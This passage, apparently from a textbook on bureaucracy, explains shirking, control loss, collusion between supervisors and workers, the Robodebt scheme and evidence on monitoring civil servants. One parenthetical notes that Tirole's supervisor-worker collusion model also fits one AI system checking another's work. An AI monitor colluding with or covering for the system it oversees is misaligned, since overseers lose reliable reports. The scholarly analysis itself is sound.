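Overloaded or incapable caseworkers may want the same things as the director. Overload raises the cost of being careful. If each hour of careful work means staying late, and its cost to the caseworker rises from 15 to 60, the bonus needed to motivate it rises from 50 to 200. Once he has no hours left, no bonus is large enough. Incapacity reduces the benefit of being careful. If a caseworker cannot interpret psychiatric reports, reading them twice might raise his accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.65, and it would take a bonus of 300 to make him do so. A director who mistakes either condition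 for laziness will spend a lot on incentives for very little improvement.

People above the office often create these conditions. Compton and Meier (2017) write in *Bureaucracy to Postbureaucracy* that elected officials turn to agencies to carry out their policies but all too often give them too few resources. Moynihan, in *Federal government employees are not ok*, writes that the US State Department and the FBI had shed staff with specialised knowledge of Iranian energy and counterintelligence, and that the war with Iran exposed the gap. He admits that it is hard to connect a particular personnel decision to a particular outcome. A superior who sees only the outcome can easily blame the remaining staff.

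One rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would happen if the supervisor sat beside the caseworker for a day.

| Condition | Would he do better while watched? | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shirking | Yes | The errors return when the supervisor leaves |
| Sabotage | Probably | The errors all favour one outcome |
| Principled dissent | No | He objected before anybody asked |
| Overload | No | The errors fall when he has fewer files |
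| Incapacity | No | The errors cluster in one kind of file, however much time he has |

### Hard cases

A caseworker who slows down to check doubtful refusals will look like a shirker in the director's totals. Suppose he used to skim ten files a day and now reads seven carefully, so his output has dropped by 30%. The ten skimmed files produced six correct decisions and four wrong ones, while the seven careful readings produce on average 6.3 correct decisions and 0.7 wrong ones. If the director wants correct decisions, the caseworker is working harder and doing a better job than before.

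The answer changes if she has told everyone to decide ten files a day to clear the queue, knowing that errors will rise. He is then going against her wishes, but hardly shirking. If he tells his supervisor what he is doing and why, it is dissent. If he slows down only on refusals, hoping that a growing queue will discredit the refusal rule, it is sabotage. His daily figures could be the same in all these cases.

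Working to rule, where staff follow every procedure to the letter until the office can barely function, is also hard to classify. An auditor would find perfect compliance, but the staff are deliberately defeating the procedures' aim, which makes it sabotage by the definition above. However, unions usually announce it, and an announced slowdown is closer to a bargaining move than to hidden action.

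The frightened dissenter is probably the hardest case to judge from outside. He believes the rule is unlawful but expects punishment if he says so, so he quietly leaves the files it covers at the bottom of the pile. Like a shirker, he would behave better while watched. A supervisor should expect more of this hidden delay the more she punishes objections.

### How much shirking there is

Absence is the easiest kind of shirking to measure, but official registers are unreliable because the people who keep them may be covering for themselves or their colleagues. Chaudhury, Hammer, Kremer and colleagues (2006), in *Missing in Action*, therefore sent enumerators on unannounced visits to primary schools and health centres to look for each member of staff in person. They surveyed teachers in Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda, and health workers in all of these countries except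 Ecuador. On average, 19% of teachers and 35% of health workers were absent. The rate ranged from 11% in Peru to 27% in Uganda for teachers, and from 25% in Peru to 40% in India and Indonesia for health workers.

These rates are not rates of shirking. They include people who were on approved leave or official errands, and so overstate it. They also leave out people who turned up and did nothing, and in India only about half of the teachers were teaching when the enumerators arrived. The incentives were close to the fixed-pay case. Among the heads of nearly 3,000 Indian government schools, only one reported that a teacher had lost the job for repeated absence. (Experimenters have since cut teacher absence in India by paying for attendance that a camera recorded.)

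Evidence from richer countries is less direct. *The mismatch between potential and actual shirking in a model of bureaucracy* (Ciccia, Distefano and Reito, 2022) plots absence in 2015 at the provincial offices of Italy's social security institute, where the monthly average ranged from roughly 16% to 26%. The paper does not treat every absence as shirking, and rates that high presumably include ordinary leave. It also cites Burda and co-authors (2020), who used the American Time Use Survey to estimate how much time people spend not working while at work. That is closer to shirking than absence is, but it depends on people reporting their own idleness. Press stories, such as the one about an Italian hospital employee who allegedly drew his salary for fifteen years without turning up, do not show how common shirking is.

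Ciccia and colleagues also argue that there may be little shirking in an office full of people inclined to shirk. In their model, some officials are dedicated and the rest will idle if they gain more from idling than from working. The manager knows the proportion of each type but cannot tell them apart, and she chooses a bonus for success. Suppose a dedicated official's day is worth six times as much to the manager as an idle day is to a shirker. Solving the model with that ratio gives the following results.

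| Potential shirkers | What the manager does | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pays no bonus | 10% |
| 25% | Still pays no bonus | 25% |
| 40% | Pays a moderate bonus | 10% |
| 50% or more | Pays enough to stop all shirking | None |

When there are few shirkers, a bonus would go mostly to people who would have worked anyway, so the manager tolerates the loss. If idleness is attractive enough, the pattern disappears and actual shirking rises with the share of potential shirkers. Shirking also rises this way in an office with fixed salaries, because the manager has no bonus to adjust. The result is therefore of limited comfort to most civil services.

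### Why many officials work anyway

Government employees can have reasons to work hard even when their pay is fixed. In *Working, Shirking and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates (1997) studied how American federal, state and local employees use their effort, drawing on surveys, observational studies, administrative performance records and computer simulations. They concluded that these employees work hard, that the reasons include the kind of job they were recruited to do, their fellow employees and the members of the public they serve, and that supervisors' power to coerce has little to do with it. A reviewer in the library journal *Choice* summarised the motives as "functional" preferences, meaning commitment to the job and its public importance, and "solidary" ones, such as the expectations of peers.

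This is good evidence that $m$ is often large. It is weaker evidence that coercion would not work, because American supervisors have few means of coercion and may differ too little from one another to show an effect. Colleagues can also discourage effort. Ciccia and colleagues retell an Italian comedian's joke that it is easy not to shirk in Milan, where your friends are all at work and there is nobody to talk to in the bar. If half of a school's teachers stay away on Fridays, a new teacher who wants to fit in will stay away too. Brehm and Gates's findings are therefore compatible with the absence survey, because attention to colleagues could sustain hard work in one office and absence in another.

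Waterman and Meier drew a more general objection from such variation. They complained that scholars had produced many principal-agent studies of elected officials and agencies but had hardly tested the two assumptions behind them, that the parties' goals conflict and that the agent knows more than the principal. They thought both should be treated as variables, because either may fail to hold in a particular case.

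A defender of the theory can accept all of this. Goal conflict is already a variable in the bonus example, where it depends on $m$ and on the cost of care, and the official who doesn't mind effort appears in Holmstrom's own footnote. Ciccia and colleagues likewise describe their dedicated officials as people who get no benefit from idling. The objection therefore applies more to researchers who assume conflict without checking than to the mathematics. But if $m$ can take any value, the theory is compatible with both a diligent office and an idle one, and it predicts neither until somebody measures $m$ separately from the effort it is supposed to explain.

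Langbein attempted this with US federal employees. She separated those who liked their work more than their pay from those who liked their pay more, and compared how each group used discretion. More discretion went with higher productivity among people who preferred the work and lower productivity among those who preferred the pay, as the theory implies once $m$ varies. But the employees reported their own productivity, and people who enjoy their jobs may think better of what they produce.

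## What layers of hierarchy add: distortion, collusion and lost responsibility

Even a caseworker who loves his job can act only on the instructions that reach him. In a large office, those instructions pass through several people, and what he learns from his files goes back up through the same people.

### Control loss

The economists' standard account of what this costs comes from Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is $a$ at every step, an organisation with $n$ levels achieves

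$$A=a^{\,n-1}$$

of what the person at the top intended. Suppose a minister's order passes to a department head, a director, a regional manager, a supervisor and finally a caseworker, and each of these five carries out 90% of what he or she hears. The caseworker then does $0.9^5$, or 59%, of what the minister intended. The missing 41% is the control loss.

Information can be lost or distorted as it passes through a hierarchy even when nobody is lazy or disloyal. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings from one to the next. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes how a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version. Williamson expected larger losses where subordinates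 also have their own aims.

The 59% figure assumes that every level loses the same share, that the losses accumulate, and that nobody lower down restores what was lost higher up. The last assumption seems the weakest. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend it by saying that an order the boss has garbled is unlikely to reach the worker in its correct form, but a caseworker can look up the statute. If each level lost 10% of what reached it intact but restored half of what had been lost earlier, 84% would survive five handovers, and the share would stay above 83% however many handovers were added.

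An office can also shorten the chain by giving each manager more people. With ten subordinates per manager, 100 caseworkers need three levels, and 81% of the director's intentions survive. With five per manager, they need four levels, and only 73% survive. However, a manager with five subordinates has more time for each of them. If that extra time raises $a$ from 0.9 to more than 0.932, more of the director's intentions survive in the four-level office than in the three-level one.

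In Williamson's model, control loss limits how large a firm can profitably grow. Suppose a worker who carried out every intention from the top would be worth 100,000 a year, and costs 60,000 including his share of the managers' salaries. If each handover loses a tenth of the value, his work is worth 65,610 after four handovers and 59,049 after five, so a firm with five would lose money. The loss would eventually show up in its accounts. A benefits department sells nothing, so it could keep adding levels well past that point without anyone noticing.

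Mookherjee (2009) points out in *Incentives in Hierarchies* that Williamson assumed a value for $a$ without explaining where it came from. Economists who later tried to derive it from shirking found this surprisingly hard. In a 1978 model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, supervisors can shirk too, but their own supervisors catch some of them. If workers do not know exactly when they are being watched, an owner who makes enough profit supervising one team can repeat the same wages and team size at every level, and the firm can grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result because they think it depends on bold extra assumptions. Mookherjee thinks that it survives many realistic variations, and that economists still lack a good incentive-based explanation of why size hurts firms. The case for control loss therefore rests more on experiments like Bartlett's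 than on the theory of shirking.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated one superior and one honest subordinate across 100 decisions, and control suddenly collapsed in eight of ten runs. The collapses appeared only after they assumed that a superior who asks slightly worse questions gets disproportionately worse answers, and they acknowledge that the model proves nothing.

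How much control is lost between levels also depends on what the superior is trying to control. In *The transmission of control through organizational hierarchy*, Ouchi (1978) examined 215 departments using 2,363 questionnaires. He distinguished behaviour control (prescribing and watching how people work) from output control (judging them by results). Output control passed down through three levels with relatively little loss, while behaviour control showed almost no consistency between levels. Ouchi attributed this inconsistency to local conditions, which seem to determine how closely each manager watches the people below.

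If the benefits office is similar, an instruction to judge caseworkers by how many files they decide will reach every team more or less intact, but an instruction to watch how they read medical letters will turn into whatever each supervisor finds practical. Ouchi measured how consistently different levels used each kind of control, not the share of anyone's intentions that survived, so his data do not supply a value for $a$. An output target can also reach every team unchanged and still poorly reflect what the director wants.

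### Reports on the way up

Downs expected hierarchies to distort both the orders going down and the information going up. Officials interpret orders to suit themselves, their section or a favourite policy, and after enough levels the people at the bottom may be doing things unrelated to the goals at the top. The information that reaches the top is too optimistic and too close to what the superiors already believed.

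He thought that under common conditions these errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. When all the supervisors want to please the person above them, they all understate the backlog, whereas with random errors some would overstate it and others would understate it. If there are 1,000 overdue files and three levels each cut the figure by a tenth, the director reads 729.

His remedies were duplicate channels of information and ways of bypassing intermediate levels. These let people at the top check how much the official channel distorts, though they look wasteful. Suppose each of four levels has an even chance of passing on a piece of bad news. The director then hears it about 6% of the time. If she also has a clerk who reads the tribunal's judgments and passes on half of what matters, she hears it 53% of the time.

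That gain depends on the clerk being independent. If he clears each judgment with the supervisors before mentioning it, he adds very little. The director also has to want the information. Downs thought every top official realises how much of the organisation's behaviour makes no sense given its formal goals, and so goes to great lengths to avoid attracting a thorough outside investigation. He offered all of this as hypotheses, which he did not test.

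### Deals between supervisor and supervised

A supervisor who knows exactly what is happening may also hide it as a favour to the people he supervises. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed an organisation made up of a principal, a supervisor and a worker. Only the worker produces anything, and the supervisor's job is to observe him and report to the principal. (The same structure arises when one AI system checks another's work.)

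In Tirole's example, the worker makes pieces, some of which are faulty. The principal can base the worker's pay on delivery but not on true quality, so a production engineer takes a sample and reports the number of faulty pieces. The engineer can hide faulty pieces but cannot invent them, because the worker would demand to see them.

If the engineer and the worker cannot make private deals, the principal can get honest reports by paying the engineer the same wage whatever he reports, since he then gains nothing by lying. A steady wage is also the least expensive way to employ him, because he dislikes risk. The principal can then set the worker's pay as if she had inspected the sample herself.

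Suppose the worker faces the same odds and the same effort cost of 15 as the caseworker with his files, so a bonus of 50 for each clean sample is just enough to make him careful. If the engineer finds a fault and reports it, the worker loses 50 and the engineer gains nothing. Even a small favour from the worker is therefore enough to keep the engineer quiet, and the worker then collects his bonus every time without taking any care.

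The principal might try paying the engineer for each faulty sample he reports. If she pays less than 50, the worker can outbid her. If she pays 50, the engineer has no reason to hide a fault he has already found, but the two men could make their deal before the work starts. She then pays 50 either way, to the worker for a clean sample or to the engineer for a faulty one, so the pair can agree that the worker will skip the effort, save the 15 and share the proceeds. If she pays more than 50, they would profit from faults. Tirole proved that no payment based on the engineer's reports can solve this, so an engineer who would be well worth hiring if he were honest becomes useless to her.

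He cautioned that complete uselessness is specific to this example. If the principal later learns how many pieces customers returned, she can tie the engineer's pay to that number, which gives him a reason to be strict. If her profit can be measured and the engineer does not mind risk, she can let him keep all of it in return for a fixed fee, which leaves him no reason to deceive her. Neither arrangement is easy to copy in a benefits office.

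### What a reward for honesty must cover

In other cases a reward does prevent collusion. Mookherjee describes Tirole's 1986 model, in which the supervisor sometimes finds proof of how easy the task was. He can suppress the proof but not forge it.

The same reasoning applies to the unit in the benefits office whose costs only its head knows. When costs are low, the head keeps a surplus of 10,000. The director sends an inspector, who finds proof of low costs in 60% of the units that have them. The proof would save the director 10,000, but the head would pay the inspector up to 10,000 to hide it. The director therefore has to promise the inspector at least 10,000 for producing it.

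The subordinate will offer favours up to the amount he stands to lose, and in general the reward has to cover what those favours are worth to the supervisor. If the head would go to 10,000 worth of trouble to provide favours worth only 4,000 to the inspector, a reward of 4,000 is enough.

The director pays 10,000 to save 10,000 but can recover the money by lowering the inspector's salary. Half of the units have low costs, so the inspector expects to earn the reward in 30% of inspections, an average of 3,000 per inspection. An inspector who did not mind risk would accept 3,000 less in salary, and collusion would cost the director nothing. Most people would want extra pay for the uncertainty.

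The director can also reduce the surplus that the head has to protect. The choice of contracts that cut his surplus to 6,000 would also cut the necessary reward to 6,000, but it leaves 400 cases undecided whenever the head reports high costs. So even if nobody ever colludes, the possibility of collusion means that the director pays more for inspection or gets less work done.

According to Mookherjee, even a supervisor too cautious for any reward to influence him would be worth having if he cost little enough. He would pass on proof that the task was hard, because the subordinate wants the principal to see it.

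### Foremen and the favours they receive

Favours inside an organisation are seldom paid in cash, since a payment would be evidence against both parties. Tirole took his best examples from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly in a book published in 1963. Foremen usually sided with their employees, so getting information from them about their workshops was very hard. In return, a foreman had a better atmosphere in his shop and less trouble, and when things went wrong the employees blamed people higher up instead of him. Technical engineers protected the privileges of their maintenance workers in much the same way.

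These observations fit the model, but they also fit kinder explanations. Crozier wrote that common sense and even the general interest often led controllers to falsify information so that a group could reach an adequate result. Those controllers seem to have been correcting for an unrealistic target more than repaying a favour. Tirole's other examples, such as a colonel who covers for his regiment or a thesis adviser who oversells his student, are casual observations. He added that visible collusion understates the problem, because organisations structure themselves to prevent it.

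He gave two reasons why supervisors tend to side with the people below them. First, the worker knows what the supervisor saw, or at least how hard he worked himself, so he can tell whether the supervisor kept to their bargain. Second, senior people change jobs more often, so a supervisor has less time to build an understanding with them. Where the people at the bottom move on sooner, as in a conscript army, those at the upper levels may make deals with each other instead.

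Three familiar features of bureaucracy make more sense in this light.

Unwritten deals depend on repeated contact, so an organisation may want to move supervisors before they settle in. Tirole pointed to the French *grands corps*, whose members move between organisations and have secure jobs and wages, and to consulting firms, whose staff have only a brief relationship with the people they assess. But newcomers know less about the work, so a director who moves her supervisors every year will get more honest but less informed reports.

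Weak incentives can limit collusion between a supervisor and his staff. A supervisor who can award any number of bonuses can trade them for favours from the whole team. If he can only divide a fixed sum or recommend one person for promotion, rewarding one caseworker leaves less or nothing for the others. This prevents a deal with the whole team, but he can still favour part of it.

**Impersonal rules.** A rule may bar a foreman from giving a worker the day off even if he alone knows that the reason is good. This wastes his knowledge, but superiors can check fairly easily whether he followed the rule, and he cannot sell exceptions. Rules can also protect subordinates from a supervisor who might otherwise dismiss them out of personal dislike, or threaten to dismiss them to extract favours.

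So some of the rigidity that frustrates claimants may be a deliberate precaution against the staff handling their claims. A director cannot use the model to work out how much rigidity is worth having, because that depends on how common such deals would be without it.

### Many hands and convenient ignorance

Hierarchy also makes it harder to decide who should answer for a mistake. In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in different ways to what a government does, so it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

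Suppose the benefits office sends out thousands of unlawful refusals. A policy officer drafted the rule, a lawyer cleared it with reservations, a manager removed the reservations to save space, a programmer built the letter and a caseworker sent it. Blaming the director because she holds the top post may punish somebody who had no part in the error, but if the office accepts blame collectively, no individual has to explain anything.

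Thompson rejected both solutions and argued for judging each official personally. In his view, officials are responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and they did not act from excusable ignorance or under compulsion. They are not excused because somebody else would have done the same thing. Since ignorance can be an excuse, officials can benefit from not knowing.

Suppose the director suspects that a money-saving scheme is unlawful, and that she would lose 40 points of standing by cancelling it. If she read a lawyer's warning and went ahead anyway, she would face a one-in-four chance of exposure and a penalty of 200 on the same scale. The average penalty would be 50, which is more than she would lose by cancelling, so she would cancel. But if she never asks for advice, she can plead ignorance, and the penalty for exposure falls to 60. The average penalty is then 15,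 so she goes ahead without asking. Subordinates who understand her position will not volunteer the answer either. If failing to ask carried the same penalty as going ahead knowingly, she would do better to find out.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a longer period. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they received benefits. The department could then demand money that the person did not owe.

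APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator, reports that the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but that the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income provisions of the Social Security Act.

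Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Commission traced knowledge of the scheme's conflict with social security law back to its inception. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which looked after the legislation, advised that averaging did not fit the law. In early 2015, a briefing told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards omitted the warning and stated that no new legislation was needed.

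Later warnings got no further. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, which avoided a more authoritative ruling that might have stopped the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that cast serious doubt on averaging, and the department left it as a draft.

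Holmes concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept quiet, aware that the minister wanted the scheme and that the promised savings depended on averaging. She also found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice on legislation had changed, a finding he rejected. In her preface, which APRA reproduces, she remarked on how far public servants would go to oblige ministers seeking savings, and condemned "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light".

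Downs's account of optimistic reporting explains this better than the random garbling Bartlett studied, because the legal doubts repeatedly disappeared in ways that suited the people above. The collusion also differed from the kind Crozier saw among foremen, since senior officials were protecting a policy their ministers wanted, at the expense of Cabinet and the public. It is harder to establish whether they expected anything in return, because an official who knows what his minister would like to hear can provide it without a deal.

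Duplicate channels existed, but Holmes named four that had not hindered the scheme: the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Office of Legal Services Coordination, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and the tribunal. The Ombudsman had investigated in 2017, but he depended on the departments for much of his information, and Holmes found that officials had misled his office. A director's second source can fail in the same way if the clerk who provides it checks with the supervisors first.

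Working out who had known what took 115 witnesses, 303 hours of hearings and more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes placed her referrals of individuals for further investigation in a sealed chapter. Her 57 recommendations included changing the law so that investigators could pursue agency heads who had already left office. She also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs legislation and include the underlying legal advice. Ministers could then read the advice in the lawyers' own words, which would make it harder for them to say later that nobody had told them.

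## Monitoring: inspections, records and complaints

A minister checks her department's work when she reads the lawyers' original advice instead of trusting the department's summary of it. How well such checks control subordinates depends on how often superiors make them and what happens to anyone they catch.

### How often to inspect

Suppose the benefits office pays fixed salaries, and a caseworker saves effort worth 15 on every file he skims. The director reopens some finished files at random. If she finds that he skimmed one, he loses something he would give 100 to keep, such as a promotion. Let $p$ be the chance that she catches him, $F$ the penalty and $g$ his gain from shirking. He takes care if

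$$pF\ge g,\quad\text{that is, if } p\ge \tfrac{15}{100}=15\%.$$

If a check always exposes skimming, the director has to inspect at least 15% of files to deter it. At 20 per check, this costs the office an average of 3 per file. In the earlier example, the bonus that induced the same care left the caseworker a surplus of 30 per file.

Checks are less useful if the director can see only whether a decision was right. Caseworkers who skim get 40% of files wrong and careful ones get 10% wrong, so care reduces the chance of failing a check by only 30 percentage points. The condition becomes $0.3\,pF\ge g$, so she has to inspect half of all files. She will also punish careful caseworkers for unlucky errors on one file in twenty.

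The formula suggests that she could save money by raising the penalty and inspecting fewer files. With a penalty of 1,500 and checks that always expose skimming, she would need to inspect only 1% of files. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* compares this reasoning to a recommendation that governments "hang tax evaders with probability zero", and points out that real firms spend a great deal on catching dishonest employees. One likely reason is that checks are sometimes wrong, so an enormous penalty would ruin a few careful people by chance. Civil service rules also rarely allow any penalty worse than dismissal, and they make dismissal slow.

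Successful inspections are hard to keep up because they stop finding problems. A new director who sees 150 clean files in a row may decide that the checks are a waste of money. Once caseworkers notice that she has stopped checking, they again have an incentive to skim files.

### Whether subordinates know when someone is watching

The calculation also assumes that the caseworker cannot tell which files the director will check. In their model of supervisors watching other supervisors, discussed earlier, Calvo and Wellisz found that whether supervisors can keep control in a large organisation depends on this assumption.

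Suppose a supervisor divides her week equally among twelve caseworkers. If they can see when she is watching, each works carefully for a twelfth of the week and skims files for the rest, however severe the penalty. If they cannot tell, a caseworker who skims a file has a one-in-twelve chance of being caught, and a penalty of 180 is enough to keep all twelve careful all week.

Mookherjee explains that if everyone knows when they are being watched, keeping 100 caseworkers careful takes 100 supervisors, who need just as much watching themselves. The person at the top eventually runs out of hours, a limit that random audits remove.

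Written files let the director check a caseworker's work later. A caseworker reading a medical letter unobserved does not know whether anyone will check the file. The director loses the benefit of this uncertainty if she announces that she will check only claims above a certain value, because he can then skim the others. A friendly supervisor can also remove the uncertainty by warning his team. Mookherjee describes a model by Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée in which external auditors cross-check the reports of internal auditors, who may be protecting the people they audit.

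### Patrols and alarms

A director can also wait for someone to complain. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this with active inspection in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a study of how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. They called inspection "police patrols" and relying on complaints "fire alarms". According to Magazinnik's summary, Congress patrols by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. With fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and relies on them to watch the agencies.

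McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer alarms to patrols because interest groups bear most of the burden of alarms. Legislators can then spend their time on problems their constituents care about and claim credit for solving them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that seldom patrols may still be holding agencies to account. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) suggests a less flattering motive, describing patrols as mundane work that Congress has tended to avoid, while alarms attract headlines.

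The two methods also find different errors. Suppose the benefits office decides 1,000 claims, wrongly refusing 60 and wrongly granting 40. Thirty of the wrongly refused claimants complain, and so do 70 people whom the office was right to refuse. The director can check at most 100 claims.

| Files she checks | Wrongful refusals found | Wrongful grants found |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample (on average) | 6 | 4 |
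| The 100 complaints | 30 | 0 |

She finds three times as many errors through complaints as through a random sample, but she can learn very little from complaints about the office's overall accuracy. If complaints halve next year, caseworkers may have become more accurate, or claimants may have given up on complaining. Only the random sample lets her estimate that about a tenth of decisions are wrong.

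A director also has to decide whom to believe. Some scholars thought that expert officials could always mislead legislators, while others thought that oversight was enough to prevent it. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) argues that it depends on who complains. Legislators can learn from someone who shares their interests, goes to some expense to complain or would suffer for lying. By that reasoning, a director should take more notice of a claimants' charity that has been right before than of an anonymous letter.

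### Favours that nobody reports

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast 2003) starts from the zero in the table. Clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them something but keep quiet when they wrongly receive it. An official who wants to stay out of trouble therefore has a reason to give clients what they ask for.

Suppose a caseworker has read a file carefully and is 80% sure that the claimant does not qualify. The director investigates every complaint and checks a fraction $r$ of the claims the caseworker grants. He loses 100 for each error she finds. As in Prendergast's model, clients know the right answer and complain only when the caseworker has wronged them.

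If he refuses the claim, there is a 20% chance that he is wrong and the claimant complains, so he expects to lose 20. If he grants it, he is probably wrong, but only a routine check would reveal this, so he expects to lose $80r$. He will make the decision he believes in only if

$$80r\ge 20,\quad\text{that is, if } r\ge 25\%.$$

If the director checks only 10% of grants, he expects to lose just 8 by granting, so he grants a claim that he thinks is bad. She can correct this in any of three ways:

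1. She can raise the checks on grants to 25%, even though nobody has complained about them.
2. She can investigate only 40% of complaints, which reduces his expected loss from refusing to 8.
3. She can let him keep working on the file until he is 91% sure that it should fail.

Bureaucracies are known for pestering people over routine cases, ignoring legitimate complaints and taking too long, and each remedy resembles one of these faults. Prendergast argued that such practices can be sensible ways to keep officials honest. The remedies also bias oversight against clients, because the superior corrects too few wrongful refusals and puts extra effort into finding wrongful grants.

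As evidence that officials give in, he cited press reports, including one that American tax investigations fell sharply after Congress increased its scrutiny of the tax service, because auditors feared for their jobs. This fits the model, although auditors might also have been busy responding to the new scrutiny. The model's assumption about complaints is more doubtful in a disability office, where ill claimants may lack the energy to appeal. If only a fifth of wrongly refused claimants complained, the caseworker would expect to lose 4 by refusing, and checking 5% of grants would be enough to stop him from giving in. Unreported wrongful refusals would then be the director's larger problem.

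### Records that have consequences

The theory predicts that recording someone's conduct will change it only if the record has consequences. Two experiments in the Indian district of Udaipur come close to testing this directly, because the same charity, Seva Mandir, kept the records in both.

*Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna 2005) studied the charity's own single-teacher village schools. In the monitored schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of every day with a camera that stamped the date and time. The charity paid the teacher 500 rupees for a month with ten or fewer valid days, plus 50 rupees for each valid day beyond ten. Teachers in the other schools kept their flat salary.

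Researchers made unannounced visits to both groups. Teacher absence averaged 42% in the comparison schools and 22% in the schools with cameras. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests and were 40% more likely to be admitted to regular schools. *Monitoring Works*, a later version by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, counts 57 schools with cameras out of 113.

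That version tried to separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the pay. By 2010 the title had changed to *Incentives Work*, and the paper concluded that the teachers' response to pay alone could explain the difference between the two groups (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan 2010). Part of the evidence came from the pay formula. Near the end of a month, a teacher who had missed too many days to exceed ten days of attendance could earn nothing more by coming to work, although the camera was still there. These teachers came to work more often when a new month began and they could earn more by attending again.

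*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports on the other experiment, which involved government nurses at rural health posts. The nurses had to stamp a register several times a day with a machine that printed the date and time. Seva Mandir collected the records, but the district's health administration controlled the penalties. It had promised to cut the pay of nurses absent more than half the time and to suspend persistent offenders.

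At first, attendance rose sharply. Within a few months, however, the administration was letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", when official duties supposedly took them elsewhere. The stamping machines still produced records, but nurses no longer lost pay because of them. About eighteen months after the start, monitored nurses came to work no more often than the others.

The difference may be due to the nurses not being the charity's employees. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, had a similar worry about extending the camera scheme to government schools, whose teachers often have more political power than those in informal schools. A charity can enforce a pay formula on staff who have little protection, but a district health officer has to keep working with the nurses and perhaps with politicians who take their side.

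### Audits, tracked phones and telephone calls

A good deal of theft can persist even when officials know they will be audited. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but some randomly chosen villages were told before construction began that their projects were certain to be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the roads should have cost. The guarantee of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%.

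A large share of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Audits did not always detect corruption, and the penalty was not always heavy when they did. Olken noted that auditors mostly found procedural faults, which would seldom support a prosecution. Some of the corruption also changed form, as project officials in the audited villages hired more of their relatives.

Olken also tested fire-alarm monitoring, by sending villagers hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. The invitations reduced theft from wages but had little effect on theft of materials, which accounted for more of the money. A labourer who has not received his wages will complain himself, but if the road has too little gravel, each villager can leave the complaint to someone else.

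*Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus, Sukhtankar and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme in the Indian state of Telangana that paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. The government told officials in randomly chosen areas that it would measure their performance by telephoning farmers. The number of farmers who did not receive their money fell by 7.8%. The gain was modest, but the monitoring cost only 3.6 cents for every extra dollar that reached a farmer. Such calls reach people who would never have complained. They would be less effective at finding wrongful payments, because farmers who are wrongly paid have the same reason to keep quiet as the clients in Prendergast's model.

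Paraguay's agriculture ministry gave agricultural extension workers, who visit farmers to advise them, phones that let supervisors track their location. Dal Bó, Finan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, found that the phones raised the share of farmers visited in the previous week by about six percentage points. Before assigning the phones at random, the researchers asked supervisors which workers should get them first. The workers whom supervisors chose responded more strongly. Supervisors evidently knew which workers needed monitoring, so a ministry that distributed phones without asking them would have wasted some.

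Other trials suggest that information alone does little. *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2020) evaluated a programme of school inspections in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Inspectors assessed nearly all of the 1,774 schools in the programme, gave them informative ratings and drew up an improvement plan for each. The programme changed nobody's incentives, and neither school management nor pupils' results improved. The government still considered it a success, and similar inspections spread to more than 600,000 schools.

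Callen, Gulzar, Hasanain and colleagues studied a smartphone app in Pakistan's Punjab province that sent health inspectors' reports on rural clinics to senior officials (*Data and Policy Decisions*, 2020). The inspectors, who were subordinates themselves, had roughly doubled their inspections after six months, but after a year the estimated increase was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

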